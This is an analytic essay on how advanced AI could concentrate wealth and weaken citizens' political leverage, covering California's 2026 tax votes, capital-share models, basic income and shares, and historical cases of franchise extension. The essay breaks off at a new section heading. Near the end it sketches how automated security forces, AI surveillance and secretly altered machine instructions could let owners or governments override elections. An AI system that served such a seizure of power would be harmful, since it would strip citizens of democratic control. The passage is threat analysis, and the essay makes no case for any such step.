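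For billionaires as a group, spending $378 million to avoid a $100 billion tax was a sensible investment, because it would pay off if it reduced the tax's chance of passing by just 0.4 percentage points.

The money may well have decided the result. If 12 million people voted, the 5.6-point margin was about 672,000 votes, and the tax would have passed if a little over 336,000 opponents had switched sides. To have changed that many votes, the campaign would have spent about $1,125 on each. Earlier estimates for television advertising in races for governor and senator were $125 to $200 per extra vote, though spending on this scale probably buys fewer votes per dollar.

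Voters also had other reasons to vote against the tax. Governor Gavin Newsom opposed it, as did the California Teachers Association and Planned Parenthood's California organisation, which usually side with the Democrats who supported it. Opponents warned that billionaires would leave and the state would lose their income tax payments, a threat that might have swayed voters without any advertising.

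But Californians did not oppose taxing the rich in general, since in the same election they extended a higher tax on individual incomes above $371,000. ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) adds that voters upheld a 9.9 percent tax on household income above $1 million in Washington state and approved higher rates on large incomes in Colorado. Campaigns spent far less on the Washington and Colorado measures. And the taxes that passed were on income, so they do little to reach founders' unsold shares.

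By the standard of congruence, Proposition 40 is a democratic success, since the majority got what it voted for. Policy also responded perfectly to voters, because the law makes the result depend on their votes. The billionaires' influence is harder to measure, because responsiveness studies hold other people's preferences fixed and an advertising campaign works by changing them. A researcher who surveyed Californians on election day and compared their answers with the result would conclude that ordinary voters alone had decided the outcome, even if the advertising had changed enough minds to defeat the tax.

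Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on financial assets, business holdings and intellectual property. Billionaires gave $159 million to support it, according to *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026). The measure's supporters, who included firefighters' and police unions, advertised it as a way to protect pensions and retirement accounts.

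Proposition 42 may matter more than the defeat of the tax, because state legislators can't override it. Even if Californians elected a legislature that wanted to tax AI fortunes directly, it would first have to win another statewide vote against the same opponents. Owners used some of their wealth to secure a law that protects the rest, which is how unequal influence would reinforce itself according to the argument about AI. Voters can still repeal that law, and the union plans to put a billionaire tax on the ballot again in 2028 if the legislature doesn't find another way to fund health care.

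## How far AI could concentrate wealth

People who worry about the political power of AI's owners expect much larger fortunes than the existing ones California's voters were deciding about, because AI could shift income from people who work to people who own capital. How much this would concentrate wealth depends on whether AI replaces workers or makes them more useful, and on who owns the machines.

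### When machines compete with workers

In the past, more machines have usually meant higher wages. Trammell, who wrote *Capital in the 22nd Century* with Dwarkesh Patel, uses hammers to explain why. A third hammer is little use to someone with two hands, so each extra hammer earns its owner less, while people who can swing one become more valuable. Owners who accumulate capital therefore lower their own returns and raise wages. The essay cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence that capital has not easily replaced labour in the United States.

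Machines that need no workers would remove this protection. Economists often describe the relationship with a formula in which K is capital, L is labour and Y is output:

Y = (0.4 × K^θ + 0.6 × L^θ)^(1/θ)

The exponent θ measures how easily machines replace workers. It is negative when machines and workers mostly need each other, and it is 1 when a machine can do anything a worker can. Suppose K, L and Y all start at 1, so that capital earns 40 percent of income and workers together earn 0.6. Capital then grows tenfold while the number of workers stays the same:

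| θ | Output | Capital share | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.56 | 6% | 1.46 |
| 0.5 | 3.48 | 68% | 1.12 |
| 1 | 4.60 | 87% | 0.60 |

When machines and workers are complements, wages rise so much that capital's share of income collapses. When θ is 0.5, most income goes to capital but total wages still nearly double, so a falling labour share doesn't have to make workers poorer. When machines and workers are perfect substitutes, output more than quadruples and workers get none of the gain.

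AI could also make workers worse off in absolute terms. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, modelled machines that do the same work as people but still need traditional capital, such as buildings. In their model, adding these machines makes traditional capital scarcer relative to labour, which moves income from workers to the owners of that capital.

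### What a higher capital share does to incomes

Suppose capital earns 40 percent of national income, and the richest 1 percent own a third of all capital and receive a tenth of all wages. Their share of national income is then

(0.40 × 1/3) + (0.60 × 0.10) = 19.3 percent

If the capital share rises to 80 percent and nothing else changes, their share becomes

(0.80 × 1/3) + (0.20 × 0.10) = 28.7 percent

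Everyone else's share falls from 80.7 to 71.3 percent. National income would have to grow by only 13 percent to leave them as well off as before, on average, because they own two-thirds of the capital. But someone who lives entirely on wages loses two-thirds of their share when the labour share falls from 60 to 20 percent, so national income would have to triple to leave them as well off as before. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

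The example also shows that even if capital earned all income, people who owned a third of the capital would receive only a third of the income. For the top 1 percent to receive more than that, ownership would have to become more concentrated, or AI would have to raise the value of assets that the rich already own disproportionately.

AI would probably favour assets owned mostly by the rich. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, but an ordinary house contributes nothing to automated production. Companies can contribute, and in 2023 the richest 1 percent owned 54 percent of the public stock held by American households. If all capital were divided like those shares, the top 1 percent would get 45 percent of national income in the example instead of 28.7 percent.

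### The case for extreme concentration

Korinek and Stiglitz describe two ways AI raises inequality. Its developers can earn more than they spent on developing it, especially when patents or weak competition protect them. AI also changes the value of different kinds of work and capital, which can enrich people who played no part in inventing it.

Korinek and Stiglitz reach a more hopeful conclusion about the long run. If machines can replace people completely, companies can manufacture labour, and growth is eventually limited only by things nobody can make more of, such as land. The owners of those things then receive all the gains. But a government can tax land heavily without reducing the amount of land, so it can compensate workers at little cost to the economy. Korinek and Stiglitz set aside whether a government would choose to do this, but note that this might be the harder question.

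Trammell and Patel expect much more inequality unless governments tax capital heavily. Their measure is the Gini coefficient, which is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Since company shares would gain more from full automation than houses would, they suggest that income could become even more unequal than wealth is now, with a Gini of perhaps 0.95. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

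Inequality would stop rising there only if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. Historically, the rich have saved at higher rates and earned higher returns. Suppose the top 1 percent start with a third of all capital and earn 10 percent a year, everyone else earns 8 percent, and nobody spends any of it. The top 1 percent would then own half of all capital after 38 years and two-thirds after 76.

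Large investors earn higher returns partly because they can buy into private companies that small savers can't. The share of American corporate capital in private companies rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. If AI companies do most of their growing before they go public, small savers will miss much of the gain.

This forecast depends on several strong assumptions. Machines must be able to replace people in everything important, and governments must protect property but not redistribute it. Wars, lawsuits and extravagant heirs must not break up the fortunes. Human owners must also keep control of their capital rather than lose it to AI systems. The first assumption matters most, because if people were still needed, their wages would continue to limit owners' share of national income.

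In Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka's model (*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, 2026), AI's effect on inequality depends on whether it can do every essential task. If some still require people, inequality rises for a while and then falls back towards its level before AI. If AI can do them all, labour's share of income goes to zero. The model assumes that each type of asset stays as unequally distributed as it is now, so it leaves out the compounding that worries Trammell and Patel.

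In the model, the share of income that goes to AI software eventually falls to zero, and the owners of computer chips and robots receive almost everything. This happens because a company can run copies of its software on any suitable hardware, so software becomes abundant compared with hardware. The model leaves out land. Trammell and Patel think natural resources may stay near their current share of about 5 percent of income for a long time, which would make a land tax much less useful than Korinek and Stiglitz hoped. Founders of AI companies could still do very well, but in the long run they would need to own data centres and robots as well as AI software.

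### What could spread the gains

Competition may prevent AI developers from keeping much of the value they create. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) challenges the view that one company could eventually serve the whole market more cheaply than several. That view is based on the ideas that models are expensive to train but cheap to run, and that companies with more users collect more data and so build better models.

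They reply that although a leading model is expensive to train, one that is nearly as good is cheap. OpenAI spent over $100 million on GPT-4. In late 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a better model for anyone to download. Training it cost a little over $5 million, excluding earlier research. If the cost of reaching a given level of ability halves every eight months, as they report, matching a model that costs $1 billion to train today will cost $125 million in two years. User data also matters less than it did, because developers now improve models mainly by having them practise on problems with checkable answers.

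Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, are more worried. They argue that the number of companies a market of a given size can support is shrinking fast, though market growth offsets this. A developer with the best internal model may also use it to build the next one faster and keep extending its lead. If so, cheap imitations would reduce the price of last year's AI without helping anyone catch up. The evidence so far supports Goldstein and Salib on prices. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it charged $10 per million input tokens (small pieces of text). That August it charged $1.25 per million for GPT-5, a better model.

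Goldstein and Salib illustrate the possible effect of competition with a hypothetical 2045 in which global output has grown to $672 trillion a year. Four AI companies each have revenue of $10 trillion but a profit margin of only 1 percent. The companies' combined profit is $400 billion, or 0.06 percent of world output. Goldstein and Salib think such a world might have less wealth inequality than ours.

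But in their scenario, most of the other $39.6 trillion of revenue pays for energy and computing. They acknowledge that a dominant chip maker could capture the gains. Even if chip makers and power companies faced strong competition too, their owners would earn an ordinary return on an enormous amount of capital. Competition that eliminates monopoly profits still can't restore labor's share of income if companies no longer need workers.

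Customers would still benefit from lower prices. Suppose a worker's pay falls by 10 percent, but AI halves the price of things that take up 30 percent of the household budget. The cost of living falls by 15 percent, so the worker can buy about 6 percent more than before. This is a good reason to doubt that a falling labour share must mean poverty. But cheaper goods give the worker little extra to spend on political influence compared with what owners have gained.

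Continued demand for human work would limit how far AI concentrates wealth. For example, a service might need one task done by a machine and another by a person, each costing $1. If the machine's task falls to one cent, the person's task rises from 50 to 99 percent of the total cost. Automating most of the economy could therefore raise labour's share of income, as long as customers still need some work that AI can't do. People might keep this advantage longer in physical work than in office work if robots improve more slowly than software.

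Workers would not all benefit equally. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models AI as something workers build. As AI improves, engineers' wages grow faster than the economy, the wages of people such as doctors and teachers keep pace with it, and the wages of people whom AI can replace fall. The model has no capital, so when AI companies compete, all the gains go to some group of workers by assumption. The model shows that AI can create a lot of inequality without enriching owners, but it can't be used to estimate how large the owners' share will be.

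Pensions and savings accounts make many Americans part-owners of large companies, but most own very little. The bottom half of households own 1 percent of publicly traded shares, and 42 percent of Americans owned none in 2022. If AI added $10 trillion to the value of those shares, the average household would gain around $4 million in the top 1 percent and $1,500 in the bottom half, assuming about 130 million US households. These figures may omit some of what pension funds hold for their members, so the true gap could be somewhat smaller.

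### Where things stood in late 2026

Labour's share of income has not collapsed. Trammell and Patel put capital's share at up to 44 percent in American business outside farming, slightly above its historical range in rich countries. Capital's share began rising well before companies used AI on a large scale, so AI can't explain most of the increase.

The wealth of AI's founders and investors has changed much faster. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, making a 1 percent stake worth $3.8 billion, and OpenAI raised $110 billion the same month. These valuations reflect what investors expect AI to earn and could fall quickly. This wealth adds to an existing concentration that the economist Paul Krugman describes as far greater than in the Gilded Age of the late nineteenth century. He argues that AI would have done less damage in the 1950s, when taxes were more progressive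 and antitrust policy was stronger.

Employment data show only limited effects from AI. US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, although hiring had stalled, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Young people may be an exception. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but found no clear fall in the total number of employees.

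This could change within a few years. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, describe three possible paths for the American economy to 2030. Anthropic published the paper and employs some of the people who wrote it. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) gives the main results:

| Scenario for 2030 | Share of tasks using AI | GDP compared with no AI | Unemployment |
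|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | +1.6% | Little effect |
| Substantial | 12% | +8.3% | 4.6% |
| Extreme | Nearly a third | +32% | Nearly 12% |

According to the newsletter The State of AI, the labour share falls from 60 to 45.2 percent in the extreme scenario. Output grows by about a third and labour's share shrinks by about a quarter, so total pay hardly changes. Capital income is 81 percent higher than it would have been. Under the earlier example's ownership assumptions, the top 1 percent's share of income would rise from 19.3 to 22.8 percent. That is a large change for four years, but much smaller than in the earlier example, where the capital share jumps to 80 percent, and very far from the world Trammell and Patel describe. Korinek and colleagues don't treat any of the three scenarios as inevitable.

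### Should citizens get payments or shares?

Governments could offset a falling labour share with universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, or universal basic capital, which gives everyone a claim on company profits, for example through a public fund that owns shares. In Growiec and colleagues' model, both can reduce income inequality permanently, even under full automation, if the basic income is funded by taxes on capital and grows as fast as capital income.

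A basic income may not keep up with economic growth. Suppose it starts at 20 percent of average income and grows by 3 percent a year, while the economy grows by 10 percent. After 20 years it will buy 80 percent more than at the start, but it will have shrunk to about 5 percent of average income without any legislature voting for a cut. Growiec and colleagues point out that owners would have reason to lobby for slower growth in the payment, because it means lower taxes on capital.

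Shares gain value as companies grow. If capital earns 80 percent of national income, a fund that owns a quarter of all capital receives 20 percent of national income for as long as it keeps that quarter. Keeping it is hard because new companies will account for much of the growth, so the fund must keep acquiring stakes in them. Citizens must also be unable to sell their claims; otherwise many would sell when they needed money, and ownership would become concentrated again.

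Basic income also leaves ownership largely unchanged. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig (2026) modelled households that earn different returns on their wealth. Without redistribution, the Gini coefficient for wealth settled at about 0.63. Income tax combined with a basic income barely changed it, while taxes on wealth reduced it to about 0.15. People with a good basic income could therefore live comfortably while a few owners kept nearly all the capital and whatever political influence it brings.

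Wossnig's model probably overstates the drop to 0.15. It assumes that each percentage point of wealth tax drives only about 2 percent of household shares abroad, based on how rich people have responded to such taxes so far. Automation could make capital much more mobile, because a robot factory doesn't need to be near skilled workers. Trammell and Patel consider investors who put all their new money into whichever of two countries has lower taxes. With returns of 5 percent a year, the investors would take around a decade to have twice as much capital there as in the other country. With returns of 100 percent, they would take a year. Trammell and Patel conclude that taxing capital would require countries to cooperate, which they think AI may make even harder.

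In countries without major AI companies, much of the money from AI may go to owners abroad. In Wossnig's model of a country like Britain, these foreign owners collect licence fees worth about an eighth of output and gradually buy up the country's capital. The country can reach them by taxing AI revenue earned there, but not through a wealth tax on residents.

A tax on the use of AI is one way to do this. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a percentage tax on what AI companies charge for tokens. Governments would collect it in the country where customers use the AI, and cloud computing companies would check how many tokens each model had processed. A percentage is better than the fixed charge per token that some Americans have suggested. Wossnig reports a critic's estimate that token prices fall about 200-fold a year, so a fixed charge that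 began as 10 percent of the price could be 20 times the price a year later.

Irwin and colleagues would exempt AI that businesses buy for their own use from the token tax, to avoid discouraging investment. A company that replaced its accountants with AI would then pay no token tax, even though this kind of automation reduces governments' revenue from taxes on wages. The token tax could raise useful money for a while, but Growiec and colleagues expect it to become irrelevant in the long run, as income moves from AI software to the hardware it runs on. A tax on computing hardware and robots would keep raising money for longer.

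Timing affects the cost of all these policies. Jackson and Kanik find that if a monopoly supplies AI, its profits are at first too small to compensate the workers AI displaces, so the government would also need to tax the engineers and other workers who gain. Shares, by contrast, are cheapest before everyone agrees that AI will be enormously profitable, which is also when voters see the least need for a fund to buy them. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that workers would ideally have insured themselves against AI before anyone knew it was coming, and it is now too late to do so cheaply.

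Broad ownership leaves citizens less dependent on later political decisions than a basic income does. A basic income matters less over time if legislators don't raise it, while shares keep paying unless someone takes them away, dilutes them or taxes the dividends. Proposition 42, which bans new California state taxes on financial assets, would protect ordinary people's shares as well as billionaires', but it does little for people who own none.

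The independence people gain from ownership depends on who controls the shares. If the government runs the fund that holds them, a later government can cut the dividend, spend the capital or use the fund's votes to help friendly companies. Voting shares in people's own names would be harder to take away, but they would still depend on courts that enforce property rights against the companies' largest owners.

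## What citizens can withhold besides their votes

A basic income or a public fund of AI shares will last only if the people who benefit from it can defend it. They can vote against politicians who would cut it. But according to the argument about AI's owners, governments have listened to voters partly because they also needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and follow orders. If AI ends that need, votes may count for less.

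### Why elites gave poor people the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) concluded in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that fear of revolution led European elites to give the vote to people who would then tax them. When Earl Grey, the British prime minister, introduced the reform bill of 1831, he told parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow."

A small example shows the reasoning. Suppose a successful revolt is worth 100 to the poor, an attempt costs them 10, and it succeeds with probability 0.3. Their expected gain from revolting is

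0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20

Elites must therefore concede at least 20 to prevent a revolt. If the probability falls to 0.1, the expected gain is zero and they need concede nothing. (In Acemoglu and Robinson's own model a revolt always succeeds, and what varies is how much of the economy it destroys.)

AI could change two of these numbers at once. It could make a revolt less likely to succeed, but it could also make the owners' wealth a larger prize:

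| Chance of success | Value of success | Expected gain after a cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100 | 20 |
| 10% | 100 | 0 |
| 10% | 300 | 20 |
| 3% | 300 | −1 |

In the third row, elites still have to concede 20, but this is a much smaller share of what they own. In the fourth, revolt isn't worthwhile even with a tripled prize. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, inequality strengthens the poor by making revolt more attractive. This works only while the poor have a realistic chance of winning.

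Elites could try to prevent a revolt by paying the poor instead of giving them the vote. But elites have no reason to keep paying once the threat of revolt passes, so the poor have reason to doubt that the payments would continue. Suppose elites can transfer at most 3 a year, because higher taxes would drive economic activity out of the state's reach. The poor could revolt this year, and they look ten years ahead. If they expect to be a threat in two of the other nine years, they expect to receive 9 in total, including this year's payment. Revolt is worth 20 to them, so they revolt. If they expect to be a threat in seven of those years, they expect 24 and accept the money.

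Giving poor people the vote solves this problem because they can then set taxes themselves, including in years when nobody fears a revolt. They collect 3 every year, or 30 in total. Elites would rather lose 30 for certain than face a 30 percent chance of losing 150. They could lose that much because a revolt destroys property as well as seizing it.

This implies that a working class that is always ready to revolt may be less likely to get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this prediction to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state in the 1880s without becoming a democracy. German men could vote for a national parliament, but it could not appoint ministers. In Britain and France, where workers were less organised, elites extended the vote.

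The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) made the same point when it awarded Acemoglu and Robinson a share of the Nobel prize in economics. In its simplified version of their model, elites who can make binding promises never introduce democracy, because they do better by striking a bargain and keeping power.

AI companies' owners who say they would support a generous basic income also have trouble making that promise credible. They may mean it, but if they no longer need anyone's work or fear anyone's anger, they would lose little by withdrawing their support. People would be safer with rights they can enforce than with a larger payment that depends on the owners' goodwill, and they are better able to demand those rights while the owners still need them.

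Acemoglu and Robinson think causes other than fear probably mattered too, especially for votes for women. That is a large exception to the explanation from fear, since women are half the adult population. Elites' values may also have changed, rival factions may have wanted new supporters, and the middle class may have pushed for reform.

### Did revolutions abroad widen the vote?

It is hard to test whether fear of revolution causes reform, because the same economic or political crisis could produce both riots and reform. *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2011) avoids much of this problem by studying revolutions in other countries. Danish reformers did not cause the French revolution of 1848, but news from France and Germany could frighten the Danish king, who accepted a constitution and a wider franchise.

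The study covered 12 western European countries from 1820 to 1938. One additional revolutionary event elsewhere in Europe increased the share of the relevant adult population that could vote by just under 2 percentage points in the same year. It also raised the odds of a major voting reform by 108 percent, which would raise the chance from, say, 3.5 percent to 7 percent. Such reforms happened in fewer than 4 percent of the years studied.

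Aidt and Jensen also report a long-run effect of about 33 points, which is easy to misread. In their model, about 94 percent of any change in the franchise carries over to the following year. An annual effect of 2 points therefore builds up to

2 / (1 − 0.94) = 33 points

but only if the additional revolution happens every year. After a single revolution, the country would gradually return to the path it would have followed anyway.

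Revolutions had more effect on nearby countries, which makes a Europe-wide change a less likely explanation for the result. But a nearby revolution can give reformers hope as well as frighten the elite, and comparing countries by distance can't separate these two effects. The 2011 paper called the threat of revolution "a major cause" of wider voting rights, while the journal version of *Workers of the world, unite!* says more cautiously that the evidence is consistent with this theory.

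Even if workers in 1848 or 1918 won the vote because people feared their power to disrupt the economy, their descendants may not need that power to keep it.

### Mass armies and taxes on the rich

Military service may have given ordinary people more influence over taxes than the vote did. *The Conscription of Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2010) argues that when governments mobilised mass armies, people demanded that the wealthy pay more tax so that the burden of war would be shared fairly.

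The timing of tax increases fits this argument. In countries that mobilised for the First World War, the top income tax rate rose from 4 percent in 1913 to 63 percent in 1920, while in other countries it rose from 10 to 17 percent, according to *Taxation as Compensation*, a piece in the New Rambler Review on their later book. In Stanford News's *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, Scheve says that the countries most desperate for money were not the ones that taxed the rich most, which suggests that the cost of war alone does not explain the increase.

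Scheve and Stasavage's *Democracy, War, and Wealth* compares the effects of voting rights and mass mobilisation for war on inheritance taxes from 1816 to 2000. It finds very strong evidence that mobilisation raised these taxes and little evidence that extending the vote did. Acemoglu and Robinson assume in their model that poor voters will tax the rich once they can. British taxes did rise after the vote widened, from 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent by 1927, but that period includes the First World War.

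Governments began to need fewer soldiers before AI. Scheve said that precision weapons such as cruise missiles made mass armies much less useful, and he expected drones and professional soldiers to fight future wars. He therefore did not expect top tax rates to return to their post-war levels.

But taxes could have risen because people thought equal sacrifice was fair, even if no soldier threatened to stop fighting. Democracies where people cared most about equal treatment raised taxes on the rich much more than non-democracies did, although both needed soldiers. Fairness could therefore still persuade voters to tax the rich after armies stopped needing those voters, but campaigners would need a new argument that owners owe the public more. They might point out that AI companies benefited from public research or protective government policies.

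Dorr and Shin (2020) argue in *War, inequality, and taxation* that mass warfare raises taxes on the rich only when elites lack the economic resources to prevent it. If they are right, very rich AI owners could avoid higher taxes even in a war that required mass service.

### States that live on oil

Writers on AI often compare a state funded by AI to a rentier state, whose rulers can use oil money to keep the army and important families loyal. Citizens who pay little tax may also feel less entitled to a say in government spending.

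Irwin and colleagues use this comparison to argue that governments funded by AI would lose the incentive to look after their people. But they write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Citizens there have received public jobs, subsidies and free health care while having little control over their rulers. These two countries are better examples of relative than of absolute disempowerment.

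The link between oil and dictatorship is disputed. Many early studies compared countries with and without oil. But the Gulf monarchies were monarchies before they had oil, so differences between the two groups might have older causes. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, instead followed countries over long periods, some from the nineteenth century onward. They found no general tendency for a country to become less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals.

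Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that foreign companies kept much of the income from oil until the 1970s, when governments in many producing countries took control. Most of the long period that Haber and Menaldo studied therefore came before these governments received most of the money. Using the same data, Andersen and Ross found that oil did hinder transitions to democracy after that change. This is a strong reply because, in the theory, oil frees rulers from needing taxpayers only when the money reaches the government.

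Wiens, Poast and Clark (2014), in *The Political Resource Curse*, studied 166 countries from 1816 to 2006 and found that greater dependence on resource income made autocracies less likely to become democracies but had no appreciable effect on whether democracies survived. The second finding matters more for today's democracies, and it makes the oil analogy a weak reason to predict that AI will end them.

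Oil states also differ from a state funded by AI in who owns the source of income. A Gulf ruler controls the oil and can ignore almost everyone. An American government would have to tax private AI companies, so it would still depend on taxpayers, but perhaps only a few dozen would matter. The companies' owners would then gain the leverage that citizens lost. If the government nationalised the companies, it would be more like a Gulf monarchy, and the danger would come from whoever controlled the government.

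### How AI could remove each kind of leverage

Drago and Laine, in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that companies and governments invest in people largely because people's work makes them richer. They expect companies to automate junior jobs before senior ones. Once AI produces most income, powerful actors gain less from schools, health care and the freedoms that help people work productively, and more from data centres and electricity.

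The effect on taxes depends on how much of national income still goes to workers. Irwin and colleagues cite a formula by Korinek and Lockwood for the most a government can raise from taxes on labour, as a share of GDP:

s / (1 + ε × s)

Here s is the labour share, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, the government can raise at most 46 percent of GDP when the labour share is 60 percent, and at most 18 percent when it is 20 percent. People would still pay sales taxes, but if they lived on government payments, they would be returning money the government had given them, so refusing to pay would give them little leverage.

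Workers might keep their jobs and still lose the leverage they get from strikes. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay about the political effects of automation, imagines an economy in which AI runs factories and transport while people work as therapists, personal chefs and fitness instructors. These people could all be well paid, but a strike by fitness instructors can't stop a country the way a strike by truck drivers can. If customers continue to want human services, labour could keep a large share of national income and governments would still need workers' taxes, but strikes would be much less threatening.

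One objection to the essay's argument is that countries have become more democratic as more of their people moved into service jobs. The essay's answer is that the remaining material workers protect everyone else. In France, services make up about 80 percent of the economy, but workers in other sectors can still bring the country to a halt. By the essay's own account, this answer is hard to disprove, because if it is right, democracy could look healthy until AI replaces the last essential workers.

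Economic importance has never guaranteed political power, because people also need to be able to coordinate to withhold what they provide. Medieval peasants grew nearly all the food, but they were scattered and mostly illiterate, so they could rarely act together. Foreign workers do much of the work in the Gulf states but have almost no political rights, partly because governments can deport them.

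AI might make coordination harder by letting governments watch everyone closely or, as *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026) describes, by replacing public information with private information. People are more willing to join a protest when they know that many others have seen the same news and that those others know it has been widely seen. A crowded square or a national broadcast gives them that knowledge, but a personalised feed doesn't. In Ova's model, the shift to private information makes revolt happen only in extreme conditions, even if just as many people are angry.

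Ova's model also implies that a slow decline is safer for elites than a sudden one, because people revolt after a sharp fall in living standards but gradually get used to being poorer. Based on estimates of how fast people adapt, Ova calculates that the opportunity for revolution lasts about four to nine years. If people lost political power gradually while a basic income kept them comfortable, that opportunity might never arise. These results are theoretical and don't come from observing protests, but they suggest why a government could become less responsive without provoking much resistance.

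Security forces may matter more than either taxes or work, because they decide what happens when people refuse to obey. Human soldiers can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that if a government badly harms the communities its forces come from, those forces might overthrow it or let others do so. Automated forces could remove both restraints, and AI surveillance could let the government stop a protest before it started.

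Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could draft laws and help decide court cases. Citizens who could not understand the rules without AI would find it harder to challenge the government, even if the courts remained open to them. They would lose a peaceful way of resisting while automated police made other forms of resistance more dangerous.

### Pensioners and Norway

Rich democracies spend enormous sums on pensions and on health care for pensioners, even though most pensioners do little paid work, few could fight in a war, and many receive more from the government than they pay in taxes. If governments served people mainly because they needed those people's work, they would neglect pensioners.

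In American presidential elections, about three-quarters of citizens over 65 vote, compared with roughly half of those under 25. In May 1981, the Reagan administration proposed cutting Social Security benefits for people who retired early. Within days, the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a resolution opposing sudden cuts to those benefits. Pensioners had no work to withhold, but senators had good reason to fear their votes.

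Andrea Campbell argues in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that Social Security helped older Americans gain political power by giving them a secure income, time for politics and a benefit worth defending. A basic income might do the same for people who lose their jobs to AI, provided they received it as a right and could organise to protect it.

But pensioners also benefit from other people's leverage. Workers have reason to protect them, since they might otherwise have to support their own elderly parents, and most expect to grow old themselves. *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us* also suggests that people with jobs and weapons prefer to keep the existing order going to avoid chaos. If AI did nearly everyone's work, there would be no large working population to protect those who had stopped working.

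People without jobs would have more voting power than pensioners do now, because they would be the majority. But they could be much weaker in a physical conflict, because the owners and the government might have automated forces. The example of pensioners therefore shows that votes can protect people who don't work, but not that votes would still protect them if almost nobody were needed to work or fight.

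Norway is a similar case for taxes. It found large oil deposits in 1969, more than half a century after all adult men and women had won the vote. Oil made the state rich, and Norway remained one of the world's most secure democracies. This fits the finding by Wiens, Poast and Clark that resource income doesn't endanger existing democracies.

But Norway's government has continued to depend on its citizens' taxes and work. It puts its oil income into an investment fund and aims to spend only about 3 percent of the fund's value each year, so ordinary taxes still pay for most public spending. Norwegians also staff the companies, the civil service and a partly conscripted army. Norway therefore shows that an established democracy can manage a large source of income that doesn't come from its people's work, but it can't show what happens when people have no leverage left besides their votes.

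### Can votes protect people without any other leverage?

Acemoglu and Robinson's theory gives a good reason to think that votes can work without the threat of revolution. In the theory, poor people accept the vote instead of temporary payments because it will still protect them after that threat has gone. If votes worked only while people could revolt, granting them would be no more credible than promising money.

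Recent experience also suggests that redistribution does not depend only on fear of revolution. Voters in Washington state and Colorado backed taxes on large incomes in 2026, although nobody expected a revolution. Ova reports that the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, is 0.505 in the United States and 0.512 in Finland before taxes and benefits, and 0.395 and 0.273 after them. Differences in parties, unions and past elections seem a more likely explanation for Finland's larger drop than Ova's view that elites redistribute exactly as much as they must to prevent revolution. Finland's elites are unlikely to fear revolution so much more than American elites do.

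Norway's own history is less reassuring. In *Bolshevik Origins of Social Policies*, Rasmussen and Knutsen describe how its parliament rejected attempts in 1909 and 1915 to introduce an eight-hour working day. Men could already vote in 1909, and women could by 1915. Parliament passed the law in 1919, after the Russian revolution had convinced Norway's elites that they could face one too. The leader of the main employers' federation admitted that the federation would have to abandon some of its old principles.

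Votes might have achieved more if they had counted equally. The electoral system gave socialists fewer seats than their support warranted, and parliament replaced it with proportional representation, also in 1919. That reform, too, was partly driven by fear. A leading Conservative described the alternative as revolution and civil war.

When the danger faded in the early 1920s, politicians dropped proposals that had not yet become law, but the laws already in force were harder to undo. Rasmussen and Knutsen (2022), in *Reforming to Survive*, found similar reforms in many countries where elites had reason to fear revolution, and those countries still had shorter working hours at the end of the Cold War. Rasmussen and Knutsen think the main reason was that new communist parties kept the threat alive, though the shorter hours could also mean that laws outlast the threats that produced them.

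Secure elections also depend on the losers accepting the results. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that all 27 countries classified as democracies in 1920 were democracies in 2020. That is encouraging, but comparing only two dates would miss a dictatorship in between, like Germany's after 1933. The Academy says democracy lasts partly because parties and unions would lose what they had built if it ended, and partly because the public has more control over the military. AI could weaken unions and change what controlling the military means.

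A second small example shows why the military matters so much. Suppose a group of owners would gain 50 by ending democracy and an attempt would cost them 20. If they need thousands of officers and officials to cooperate, they might have a 10 percent chance of success. Their expected gain is then

0.1 × 50 − 20 = −15

so they don't try. If automated forces raise the chance to 60 percent, the expected gain becomes 10. Heavy taxes on the owners would make a coup more tempting still. If taxes raised the value of ending democracy to 100, an attempt would pay whenever its chance of success exceeded 20 percent, compared with 40 percent before.

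The pensioners' success suggests that votes could probably replace much of the leverage people now have as workers and taxpayers. Elections would still depend on the obedience of the people or machines that enforce the results. Human armies have carried out many coups, so automated forces that refused unlawful orders could make democracy safer. But a government or company that could secretly change those machines' instructions could defy an election result without the cooperation of any soldiers.

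## Whether unequal influence can grow into disempowerment

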